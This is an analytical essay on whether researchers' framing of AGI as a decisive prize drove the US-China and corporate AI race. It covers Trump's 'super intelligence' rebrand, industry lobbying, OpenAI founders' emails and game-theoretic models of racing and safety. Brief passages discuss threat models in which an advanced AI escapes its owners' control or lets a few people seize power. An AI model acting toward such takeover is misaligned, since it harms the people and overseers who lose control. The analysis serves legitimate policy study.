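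On September 12, Amodei called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that Trump responded the next day by saying the United States was ahead of China. "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins," he said. He blamed unnamed "negative forces" for the warnings, which he said were about things that won't happen.

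Trump's slogan "Whoever wins AI wins" briefly states the idea of a decisive prize. But he didn't explain what winning consists of or why it would last, and his remarks contain nothing about AI improving itself. A politician can arrive at such a slogan without governance research. In 2017, Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever became the leader in AI would rule the world. Trump's slogan came after years of research on decisive advantage, but that order doesn't show that the research influenced him.

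At the UN General Assembly on September 22, Trump announced that American documents would now call AI "super intelligence", because "artificial" made the technology sound fake. *Trump tells the UN that AI is now 'super intelligence'* (Stan, 2026) cites a Fox News report that Trump also said "whoever wins super intelligence wins". Stan could find no official transcript at the time, and outlets reported some of Trump's words differently.

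Trump used the same speech to attack people who warn about AI. He rejected any "globalist scheme" to control it, and said the people now claiming AI will kill everyone had earlier claimed global warming would do so within twelve years. Borenstein (2026), in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, points out that the 2018 UN report Trump was referring to made no such prediction. The Straits Times' *Trump at UN* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that he again called AI safety warnings a hoax. He also said he would not stifle something that would be bigger than the Industrial Revolution.

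The new name became official on September 29 with the executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). Trump signed it after a summit with technology executives, who agreed to a separate accord (Compton, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). Agencies must use the new term in letters, websites, reports and policy documents as far as the law permits, but existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep the old term (Wiley, *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, 2026).

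The order takes its definition of "Super Intelligence" from the law that already defined AI, which Trump's January 2025 order also used. The definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that people have set, so it includes spam filters. The president adopted Bostrom's word without his requirement that the system far surpass people.

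Stan says the name was borrowed from the AI labs. If so, a term that Bostrom made famous in 2014 reached the White House through companies that had been using it to describe their ambitions. Influence of this kind is plausible, but it extends only to vocabulary.

The definition may not last. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reports that Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a new legal definition. Kratsios is a former managing director at Scale AI.

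Giella (2026) found in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that agencies were mostly complying by early December, though some of their web pages mixed the two terms. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, wants Congress to reserve the new term for models that have reached or are close to superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. Federal officials who want to warn about superintelligence in that sense now have to explain that they don't mean the AI their agency already uses.

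### What officials kept and what they dropped

The researchers describe a rival, a prize, a fast takeoff, and a danger that nobody will control the result, and they usually recommend agreeing on limits beforehand. American officials kept the idea of a rival throughout. Some of Biden's advisers also accepted that AGI might be near, and his 2023 order set reporting requirements for developers of powerful models. In the second Trump administration, leading advisers dropped the idea of a fast takeoff, and the president dismissed the danger and the proposed limits.

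Trump had heard the warnings about AI well enough to describe them to the General Assembly, and he rejected them. Critics often worry about a different problem, that the warnings in research don't reach officials. Superville and Tang report that Trump even thought winning would help address the risks. This reverses the argument in most of the research, which treats racing as one of the things that makes AI dangerous. If officials choose the parts of the research that suit them, researchers can't solve the problem merely by adding more warnings when they describe AGI as a prize.

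Some of the concern about AI's dangers did reach governments, mostly in a form that security agencies could recognize. In the June 2026 White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Trump said that advanced AI makes the nation stronger but also raises new national security considerations. According to Wiley, Kratsios told the UN Security Council about American work on testing models and coordinating cybersecurity, while arguing against new international structures that could constrain innovation. The administration also set up a Super Intelligence Task Force under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, though the recent guidance Giella mentions concerned compliance.

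Politicians were not always consistent. In September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson wanted safety measures so that AI "doesn't run away", but in the same round of interviews he called losing the lead to China a threat to national security. On December 4, Trump said that the technology "might be too super" at times and called for a little care.

Katzke and Futerman claim that a government alarmed by superintelligence would prefer an agreement to a race, but this remains untested. Trump talked of a prize but denied the danger, so his conduct can't show what a government that believed in both would do. Biden's advisers came closer to believing in both and still tried to stay ahead, which counts somewhat against the claim. But it is unclear how many of them expected a fast takeoff, or how much they feared losing control of the technology.

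## Whether a race driven by commerce needs the researchers' framing

How much of the present race would exist if Bostrom had never written *Superintelligence* and no governance researcher had ever described AGI as a decisive prize? Google would still own DeepMind, the London AGI company it bought in early 2014, and China would still have announced in 2017 that it wanted to lead the world in AI.

How much the researchers' framing matters depends partly on the race. Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. Companies and officials had plenty of reasons to promote the superpower race regardless of what researchers wrote. The researchers' framing probably contributed more to the race among companies, because the fear that the wrong people would control AGI helped create one of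 the main competitors.

### What companies asked for in the name of the race

Much of the evidence that researchers made little difference comes from *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim. The paper traces how the technology industry used the story of a race with China from 2017 onward, and what companies hoped to gain from it. Transformer, whose account draws heavily on the paper, describes several uses of the story.

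Technology companies and investors have used competition with China as an argument against regulation. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate after Cambridge Analytica had harvested the data of millions of Facebook users. He warned that if the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". In 2024, opponents of California's SB 1047, a bill that would have made AI companies test powerful models for safety before release, used the same argument. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to contact their assembly members and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

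Other companies, including Palantir and Scale AI, wanted contracts and pressed for a larger Pentagon AI budget to counter China. Scale's Alexandr Wang told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. During this period, Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale won one worth $249 million.

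In its 2025 comments on Trump's AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and brought it into every proposal. It gave beating China as the reason to build data centers faster, have the government use more AI, and loosen copyright limits on training data.

The industry has since taken the argument into elections through super PACs, political committees that can raise unlimited sums. Meta started two. In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched a third, Leading the Future, which raised over $100 million and promised to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". A connected advocacy group, Build American AI, launched a $10 million campaign for a uniform national AI policy, according to a CNBC report quoted in *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, a post on the blog Pixel Envy. WIRED reported in May 2026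 that the group was running an influence operation that stoked fears about China. People's Daily, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, which has an obvious interest in the story, retold it in *From dark money campaigns to official narratives* (2026).

Hardly any of these arguments depend on AGI. Zuckerberg was defending facial recognition. Wang argued that the country that integrates new technology into warfare fastest will win, and generals have believed the same about many technologies. A country can also lose "the lead" after taking it, so the phrase doesn't imply a decisive prize. The investor Marc Andreessen came closer to describing one when he wrote that the greatest risk of AI is that China "wins global dominance", but his essay argued against safety regulation.

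Companies also cited the race with China to argue for opposite policies. Amodei wanted tighter controls on chip exports because China might otherwise build powerful AI first. Nvidia, which makes the chips, called the controls "misguided" and argued that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". Samm Sacks, a fellow at the think tank New America, calls it an open secret in Washington that you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". If she is right, a lobbyist gains little from adding a theory of fast takeoff.

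### Who persuaded whom

Like other studies of texts, this one can't show whether Congress or the Pentagon would have acted differently without the story. It also doesn't explain why the story persuaded its audience so well, which might be partly because researchers had convinced some officials that AGI was near.

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a thematic analysis of the Senate's AI hearings in 2023 and 2024, finds that industry representatives first connected unfettered AI development with American values, and that several senators then took up the connection. One speaker's warning against adopting regulations like China's makes regulation itself look foreign. But senators had been talking about China long before these witnesses testified, so the order in which people spoke is modest evidence of who persuaded whom.

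Some influential people belonged to more than one camp. Schmidt, who went from Google to the national commission on AI, used personal relationships with officials to influence policy toward China, according to an Atlantic Council fellow quoted in The Wire China's *The Bridge Builder* (2022). When the magazine asked about his turn to China, Schmidt cited the country's own goal of dominance in AI, quantum computing and robotics, which he could have read about in a Chinese government plan.

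Wang is harder to classify. The day after he attended Trump's inauguration in January 2025, he ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War". Six weeks later, as Beatrice Nolan (2025) reported in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a 'Manhattan Project'*, he and his *Superintelligence Strategy* co-authors, Schmidt and Hendrycks, warned that treating the race like the Manhattan Project could backfire.

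Even the critics who emphasize industry don't claim that it acted alone. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, Ó hÉigeartaigh writes that the narrative of China racing to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", a term that can include think tanks as well as companies. Transformer lists CSET and RAND, as well as Schmidt, among the people and groups that appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking.

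Recent pressures to treat AI as a security matter would probably exist without the researchers' framing. Chatham House, a British think tank, names four trends from 2025 and early 2026 that could take this further: a boom in defense AI, the rise of "patriotic tech", governments' wish for AI they control, and worry about a valuation bubble. None depends on a belief that the first country to reach AGI wins permanently.

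### The money at stake

Commercial competition could drive the race among companies even if their leaders had never heard of decisive advantage. OpenAI was valued at $852 billion in May 2026, according to KTVU's *Live updates* on a lawsuit between its founders. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, cited in Transformer, observes that American companies are putting hundreds of billions of dollars into data centers. A firm that falls behind in such an industry can lose customers, staff and the ability to raise money, which is reason enough to hurry.

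But the commercial motive and the idea of AGI are partly connected. In an analysis for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, Brian Merchant writes that the idea of AGI drives investment and sales to businesses and helps with marketing and recruitment. OpenAI had no discernible business model when it began, so its founders asked backers to believe in AGI rather than in its revenue.

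The claim that commerce would have driven the race anyway therefore needs some qualification. Companies would surely have built useful language models and competed fiercely to sell them, but investors might not have spent as much, or as early, on a product they expected to be merely useful. Even so, an investor can be excited about AGI as a machine that does everyone's job without accepting the researchers' framing, in which its owner will rule the world.

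### Fear of Google and the founding of OpenAI

Private emails between OpenAI's founders are the best evidence that the idea of a decisive prize mattered. Many became public because Elon Musk, a co-founder, sued the company and Sam Altman. The founders wrote them years before the lawsuit, so the emails are better evidence of their motives than what they say now, though both sides have chosen which emails to publicize.

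In May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI, and that in that case "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes the email, along with Musk's remark that a DeepMind victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

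In an email published by Tech Emails, an archive that collects exhibits from the case, Altman asked Musk about starting a "Manhattan Project for AI" at YC, the startup investor Altman then ran. In another email, Altman proposed that the mission be "to create the first general AI and use it for individual empowerment".

The emails show that OpenAI's founders feared more than monopoly, the original fear that Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* (2026) attributes to them. Many entrepreneurs would rather that someone other than Google made the next important product, without believing that it would be a decisive prize. But in 2017, Brockman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, reminded Musk that he feared an "AGI dictatorship" under Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, and told him that they feared one too. They were describing what Bostrom calls a decisive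 strategic advantage, except that a person would hold it instead of a country.

The founders soon had the same fear about one another. Axios reports that OpenAI executives worried that Musk himself "could become a dictator". PC Gamer quotes a summary that Shivon Zilis, a go-between, sent to Musk after a meeting with Brockman and Sutskever. She wrote that their non-negotiable demand seemed to be an "ironclad agreement" that no one would have absolute control of AGI. Musk later left and started a competitor.

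Musk and Altman had both read *Superintelligence*, and each met Bostrom at least once in 2015, so researchers' ideas probably influenced them. But the emails can't show that they would have felt differently without the book. They could have picked up the same idea from science fiction, which is full of people who use intelligent machines to rule the world. Altman was also asking Musk for money, and may have chosen arguments he knew would appeal to Musk.

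Still, the framing's influence on the founders is better documented than any influence on government. They said in private that they feared somebody else would win AGI, and they created an organization in response. Their rival was an American-owned laboratory, and China doesn't come up in these exchanges.

### How executives took the idea to Washington

Researchers may be partly responsible for the chain of events that critics describe even if officials learned to see AGI as a decisive prize from company executives, because the executives may have learned it from researchers.

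Altman, the obvious example, warned intelligence officials in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project," two years after asking Musk about starting one himself. According to the *New Yorker*, he added that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. The official who thought this was a sales pitch may well have been right. A sales pitch can still spread an idea from one group to another, but this one doesn't seem to have secured the funding.

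In January 2025, Altman tried a similar approach with Trump. On a 25-minute call days before the inauguration, he told the president-elect that the industry would achieve AGI during Trump's administration, according to three people familiar with the call (The Japan Times, 2025). Altman was preparing an announcement that would put OpenAI at the center of the new government's plans for AI. Trump gave him the announcement, but the administration's action plan that followed in July defined winning in a way that didn't require AGI.

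### Starting the race, speeding it up and deciding who runs it

Researchers might have helped start the race, sped it up, or changed who takes part and under what rules. The evidence best supports the claim that they changed who takes part.

It is hard to argue that the researchers started the race between the United States and China. China's 2017 plan and the American reaction to it are enough to explain that race, and defense companies were ready to exploit both. The case that the researchers started the race among companies is stronger. DeepMind was already trying to build AGI, and OpenAI's founders set out to give it a competitor. But other companies might well have entered within a few years anyway, since Google researchers had described the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in a 2017 paper that anyone could read.

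Whether safety concerns sped up the race depends largely on how much early funding motivated by those concerns mattered. OpenAI's founders first planned to raise $100 million, but Musk thought this sounded hopeless and proposed announcing $1 billion. OpenAI says the nonprofit in fact raised less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from other donors. Open Philanthropy, which is concerned about global catastrophic risks, granted it $30 million.

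These sums are small by the industry's later standards. Microsoft has invested $13 billion in OpenAI, nearly a hundred times what the donors gave altogether. Musk had foreseen the need for more money. "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it," he wrote in an email that Fortune (2024) quotes from OpenAI's own account. Both sides at the trial agreed that building AI takes enormous amounts of money, according to Matt O'Brien's *Could anything but profit steer AI?* (2026).

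Early donations to OpenAI may have mattered more than their size suggests, because they kept the laboratory going when it had nothing to sell. Suppose OpenAI brought the language-model boom forward by two years. Every later model would then arrive about two years sooner, even if companies competed no harder afterwards than they would have anyway. A speed-up of this kind is plausible, but nobody knows whether it was five years or a few months.

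The AI Now Institute goes much further, arguing in an essay on what it calls the AGI mythology that the people most vocal about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry. That is defensible as a claim about OpenAI's first years, but the amounts that Microsoft and other companies have spent make it hard to accept for the whole industry. Comparing the founders' grand statements with one another also can't establish how much faster the industry moved.

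Fear of a decisive prize could also keep companies competing at a loss. A firm that wants only profits can leave a market when costs get too high, but leaders who think quitting would hand AGI to a future dictator have a reason to stay. In theory, this is where the framing adds most to ordinary rivalry. In practice, a company with willing investors could keep losing money whatever its leaders believed, so staying in the race doesn't by itself show that they fear a decisive prize.

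The effect on who takes part requires less guesswork. OpenAI's founders wanted someone other than Google to build AGI first, and OpenAI became one of the leading laboratories. Researchers alarmed by OpenAI's own pace then left to start Anthropic, according to Transformer, and Anthropic is now also at the frontier. In both cases, distrust of whoever was ahead produced a new competitor. Without these worries, the race might still be about the same size, but these companies would be unlikely to lead it.

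Safety ideas also influenced OpenAI's rules, but with less lasting success. In a November 2015 email that OpenAI later published, Altman said he planned to have the new nonprofit's bylaws require the board's consent before the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. The nonprofit later grew into a very large commercial business, and Musk accused Altman and Brockman of abandoning its mission. In May 2026 a jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it did not decide whether they had abandoned the mission (Michigan Public, 2026).

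Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is a more recent test. The company refused to drop contractual limits on military use of its models, and in February 2026 the Pentagon labeled it a supply-chain risk. Altman then announced an OpenAI deal accepting the "any lawful purpose" language Anthropic had refused, according to an article reproduced by the Economic Security Project, an American advocacy group. So it does matter which company is in the race, but Anthropic lost government business by refusing, and a competitor took the work on the government's terms.

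Laboratory leaders have also found it hard to slow the race between countries. After Amodei called for slower progress in September 2026 and Altman and Musk agreed, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that laboratories should answer for what they create but that it was important to stay ahead of China. Qi Xijia's *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (2026), published in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, cited Reuters for his remarks and argued that Amodei also wanted to preserve the American lead. The Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group that studies internet policy, had already observed in the summer of 2026 that many of the most powerful people in AI want to believe both that the world must slow down together and that America must beat China.

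## How beliefs about the prize change the incentive to race

Wanting both a joint slowdown and an American victory can be coherent, because a government may prefer that nobody race and still race if it thinks its rival will. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps work out when this happens.

Calling AGI a decisive prize makes the gap between winning and losing seem larger. It also makes a rival who has heard the same description seem more likely to race. Warnings about loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop advanced AI, make racing seem more dangerous. A government can believe both the description and the warnings, so the description's effect on its decision to race depends on how strongly it holds each belief.

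### A worked example

Suppose two states each decide once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 60 points. Winning a race is worth 100 points and losing is worth 10, but a catastrophe leaves both states with 0. If one state races, the probability of catastrophe is *p*. If both race, it is 1−(1−*p*)², because each project carries an independent risk. A state that races alone wins unless there is a catastrophe. If both race and avoid catastrophe, each has a 50% chance of winning.

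Let *p* be 0.2. If the rival holds back, racing is worth 0.8 × 100 = 80, compared with 60 for holding back too. If the rival races, holding back is worth only 0.8 × 10 = 8. Racing is then worth 35.2, because two racers avoid catastrophe with probability 0.64 and then get 55 each on average. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, yet both would be better off if neither raced.

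Now let *p* be 0.5. Racing alone is worth 50, less than the 60 from mutual restraint. But if the rival races, racing too is worth 13.75 and holding back only 5. Each state does best by doing what the other does, which makes this a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt.

Finally, put *p* back at 0.2 but make winning worth 70 and losing 50. Holding back is now better whatever the rival does.

| One state's expected payoff | Big prize, *p* = 0.2 | Big prize, *p* = 0.5 | Small prize, *p* = 0.2 |
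|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| It races alone | 80 | 50 | 56 |
| Only the rival races | 8 | 5 | 40 |
| Both race | 35.2 | 13.75 | 38.4 |

With the big prize, a state does better by racing than by holding back until *p* reaches 0.4 if its rival holds back, or about 0.82 if its rival races. Between those values, the better choice depends on how much it trusts the rival to hold back. At *p* = 0.5, racing leaves the state 10 points worse off than holding back if the rival holds back, and 8.75 points better off if the rival races. It should therefore race if it puts the rival's chance of racing above 10/18.75, or about 53%.

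The switch at 0.4 doesn't depend on how bad losing is, since a state that races alone never loses to its rival. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, makes the same point with a similar model. In its model, if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% chance of catastrophe is enough to turn the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma, however bad losing is.

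But fear of losing strongly affects how much trust a state needs. If losing is worth 50 instead of 10 in the middle column, restraint is always the better choice. If winning is worth 70 in the first column while losing stays at 10, the game becomes a trust dilemma in which a 19% suspicion that the rival will race is enough to start a race. So a writer who plays down the prize but still presents defeat as terrible makes restraint only barely possible.

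### How a false belief comes true

Suppose *p* is 0.5, the prize is big, and each state thinks there is a 30% chance that the other will race. Holding back is worth 43.5 and racing 39.1, so neither races. Then officials in one state read a report that exaggerates the rival's ambitions, and they raise their estimate to 70%. Racing is now worth 24.6 and holding back 21.5, so their state races. The rival, which had no plans to race, then races too, because racing is now worth 13.75 to it and holding back only 5.

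The chance of catastrophe has risen from zero to 75%, and the report now looks accurate, though nobody had to change their mind about the size of the prize or the danger.

A false belief about the prize can also start a race, but racing doesn't make the belief true. Suppose the small payoffs in the last column are the real ones, but both governments believe in the big prize. Each correctly expects the other to race, so both race, and each gets 38.4 instead of the 60 it would get if neither raced. If only one government makes this mistake, the other does better by holding back, which gets it 40, than by racing, which gets it 38.4. The chance of catastrophe is then 20%, compared with 36% if both race.

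In a 2025 post for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz considers what might happen if the United States and China raced for a decisive advantage that neither could reach. One possibility is a standoff like the Cold War in which both sides have AI-enhanced weapons. Mateusz also separates four claims that advocates of racing tend to treat as one: that AI could give a superpower a decisive advantage, that it would be good for the United States to have that advantage, that the country could get it soon enough, and that racing would still be the best bet once rivals had reacted. A vivid description of the prize supports only the first claim.

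Some experimental evidence suggests that people respond to a rival's behavior in roughly this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 participants raced in pairs. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more immediately. Unsafe choices also raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

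The two researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no significant difference. A player's general attitude to risk didn't predict unsafe choices either. The best predictor of an unsafe choice was the opponent having just made one.

That fits the worked example, in which expecting a rival to race can matter more than the danger. But Fernández Domingos and Han looked for this pattern only after their main predictions failed, so it needs a new test. The setback also affected only the player who took the risks, whereas an AI catastrophe could affect everyone.

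### Two readings of one inequality

In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reduce the decision whether to race to a single comparison. Two countries each choose to develop AGI at a baseline pace or at an accelerated pace that gives less attention to risk. The first to develop it receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If they go at the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. A country that stays at the baseline while the other accelerates has a smaller chance, *x*. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents dangers such as uncontrolled AGI or war between great powers.

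A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1−*x*, a gain worth (0.5−*x*)(*A*−*B*). If this gain is more than the cost *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less, they are in a coordination game with the same structure as a trust dilemma. With made-up values of 100 for *A*, 10 for *B* and 0.2 for *x*, the gain is 27. Both countries then accelerate if the cost is 20, but if it is 40, both can hold back as long as each expects the other to.

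Despite their paper's title, Abraham and colleagues conclude that whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma depends on how the two countries perceive the rewards and the risks. Describing AGI as decisive increases *A*−*B* and pushes the two countries toward the prisoner's dilemma, unless the description also increases *c*.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that describing AGI as a decisive prize does fuel arms races and securitization. Superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage only if it could defeat nuclear deterrence and its abilities grew too quickly for rivals to catch up or interfere in time.

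A nuclear-armed rival that expected this would have a reason to attack the data centers before the project finished. Katzke and Futerman see three ways the attack might be avoided. The rival might not understand what superintelligence means, but then there would be no reason to race against it. The project might stay secret, but that is unlikely for something so large. Or the rival might expect to win, but then the race would be too close to leave time for safety.

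Winning the race would also be dangerous. A system able to defeat every army could also defeat its owner, and very rapid improvement would leave little time to invent new ways of controlling it. If the owners did keep control, the few people in charge of the system could overpower the rest of their own country, so an American victory might end American democracy rather than protect it.

The two papers disagree less about the mathematics than about whether the cost, *c*, grows with the prize, *A*−*B*. Abraham and colleagues treat the two as independent and leave any connection between them to future work. Katzke and Futerman's argument depends on that connection. They give good reasons to think it exists but don't show how strong it is, and the strength matters because doubling both the prize and the cost leaves the comparison unchanged.

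In their own example, the decision to build depends heavily on what the rival is likely to do. Suppose the United States thinks there is a 10% chance that it would lose control of a superintelligence it built. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't, which it considers just as bad as losing control. A government that cares above all about its own survival will build. Restraint becomes the better choice only if the chance that China builds falls below 10%.

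Katzke and Futerman nevertheless think a modest amount of trust would be enough for restraint. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, which would make restraint the best choice whatever the rival does and contradict their text.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will, so even very imperfect inspections might provide enough assurance. In the worked example at *p* = 0.5, the threshold is about 47%.

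They also say that the required trust falls as the gap between mutual restraint and mutual racing widens, but that isn't true in general. In the worked example at *p* = 0.41, mutual restraint is worth 60 and mutual racing only about 19, yet a 7% suspicion that the rival will race is enough to start a race, because a state that races against a restrained rival gives up only 1 point. The required trust depends heavily on how much a state would lose by racing against a restrained rival, and a bigger prize makes that loss smaller.

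Inspections might also be harder than Katzke and Futerman expect. They think a superintelligence project would need enormous, visible data centers and would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI, though they admit that more efficient algorithms or training spread over many sites could change this. But a company might reach superintelligence by improving the models it already sells, which would leave inspectors no separate project to look for.

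*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is much more pessimistic, concluding that a higher risk of catastrophe doesn't deter racing at all. A catastrophe hurts every player equally, so the loss appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out. In the RAND model, the loss *c* cancels out only once the rival has accelerated, because both countries then suffer it even if only the rival accelerates. A Lowy Institute essay on this "suicide region" explains that states would race because the alternative is guaranteed defeat, but defeat is guaranteed only if the rival is going ahead. The pessimistic result therefore depends on states believing that their rival is racing, and a race narrative might create that belief.

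*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also a RAND paper, uses one family of models in which the United States and China start in a prisoner's dilemma that ends in mutual sabotage. Adding "wonder weapons" and the option of striking first makes matters worse, but adding shared existential risks could create conditions for cooperation.

Beliefs about when AGI will arrive also affect the incentive to race. Abraham and colleagues have a version of their model with many rounds, in which countries also earn something in each round before AGI arrives. In the made-up case with a gain of 27 and a cost of 20, if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in any given round, mutual restraint can last as long as it gives each country at least about 0.8 points a round more than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 50%, restraint has to give each country at least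 7 points more. Saying that AGI is imminent therefore adds to the pressure to race, even without any new claim about the prize. In a commercial boom, countries may well also earn less from restraint before AGI arrives.

### How careful the racers are

In these models, states can choose not to race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) instead assumes that the race is already on and examines how careful the racers will be. Its model can therefore show whether describing AGI as a decisive prize makes a race more reckless, but not whether it starts one.

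In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each of *n* teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1−*e* if another team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* is called enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Telling teams that the winner will dominate everyone else is a way of raising *e*.

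Suppose no team knows its own capability or any other team's. If a team cuts its safety level *s* by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, where μ is how much skill counts. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. But with *n* teams, the team would have won anyway 1/*n* of the time, and in those cases the cut only makes a disaster more likely, by ε. The two effects balance when *s* = μ/(*en*), and if that is more than 1, the team chooses full safety. Teams therefore take more care when skill counts for more, and less when there is more enmity or there are more teams.

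The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas with μ set to 1.5. At that value, the largest possible difference in skill counts for somewhat more than dropping all precautions.

| What teams know about capability | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25% | 0% | 70% |
| Only their own | 50% | 33% | 75% |
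| Everyone's | 52% | 30% | 75% |

Halving enmity helps in every row of the table. Surprisingly, teams' knowledge of their own or their rivals' position makes things worse, because a team that knows it is weak takes risks to make up for it, and a leader who knows that a rival is close behind drops precautions to stay ahead.

Whether this counts against inspections seems to depend on what inspectors report. Learning that a rival has stopped makes restraint safer, while learning that it is one step behind may make restraint riskier. Mistakes can also be dangerous. The working paper *Information Hazards in AI Races* notes that a competitor that overestimates a rival may put too much into capability and too little into safety. A competitor that discovers it is hopelessly behind may give up, which lowers the risk.

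In the later version of that paper, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) find that races are usually more dangerous when they are more decisive, meaning that a small lead in performance brings a larger chance of victory. This is the closest thing to formal support for the critics' charge. States can act only on what they believe, so a mistaken belief that a race is decisive should also make them reckless.

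The number of teams matters for the race among companies, where distrust of the leader led people to found OpenAI and then Anthropic. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, adding a team usually increases the danger. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, because a larger field is then less likely to have a weak winner. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds something similar for firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Past a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI is no longer worth the risk to them. Starting a company to keep AGI out of the wrong hands may therefore make the race more dangerous, unless the new company is much more careful than the others.

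### Does a lead buy safety?

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of "Situational Awareness", Aschenbrenner argues that a comfortable lead would give the United States room to slow down for safety. It might have to pause for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion, or give much of its computing power to safety research. A country with a two-year lead could pause that long and still be 18 months ahead, but one with a two-month lead would end up four months behind, so it wouldn't pause.

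He calls a treaty "fanciful" because any government that took AI seriously enough to fear it would also see that if it fell months behind, it might never catch up. Each side would therefore be tempted to break the agreement, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Governments wouldn't be tempted if they thought racing was dangerous enough even when the other side held back.

A bigger lead does allow more safety, and Armstrong and colleagues' model supports this up to a point. When every team knows every team's capability, the leading team's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A lead of 0.5 therefore gives complete safety at an enmity of 0.5, but only half that at an enmity of 1. If a government builds support for a lead by persuading people that a rival's victory would be intolerable, it raises enmity and will need a bigger lead to be equally safe. Futerman raises a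 political version of this problem, doubting that leaders could talk a country out of that belief once they were ahead.

The leader's caution isn't enough to prevent a catastrophe, because the laggard can cause one too. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states deciding whether to deploy a risky technology before they have learned to make it safer. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard waits unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the laggard is fairly close, it deploys early in the hope of winning. In that case, the shared risk falls if the laggard catches up.

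A lead is most dangerous when it is large enough to make a hostile rival desperate but too small to make that rival give up. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models a possible moratorium on superintelligence, similarly describes a front-runner that can pause from a position of strength and a laggard that is tempted to cut corners to close the gap.

The experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han weakly supports the same conclusion. Players who were ahead tended to choose unsafe development less often than players who were behind. But this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis, and it depended on what the player had done in the previous round.

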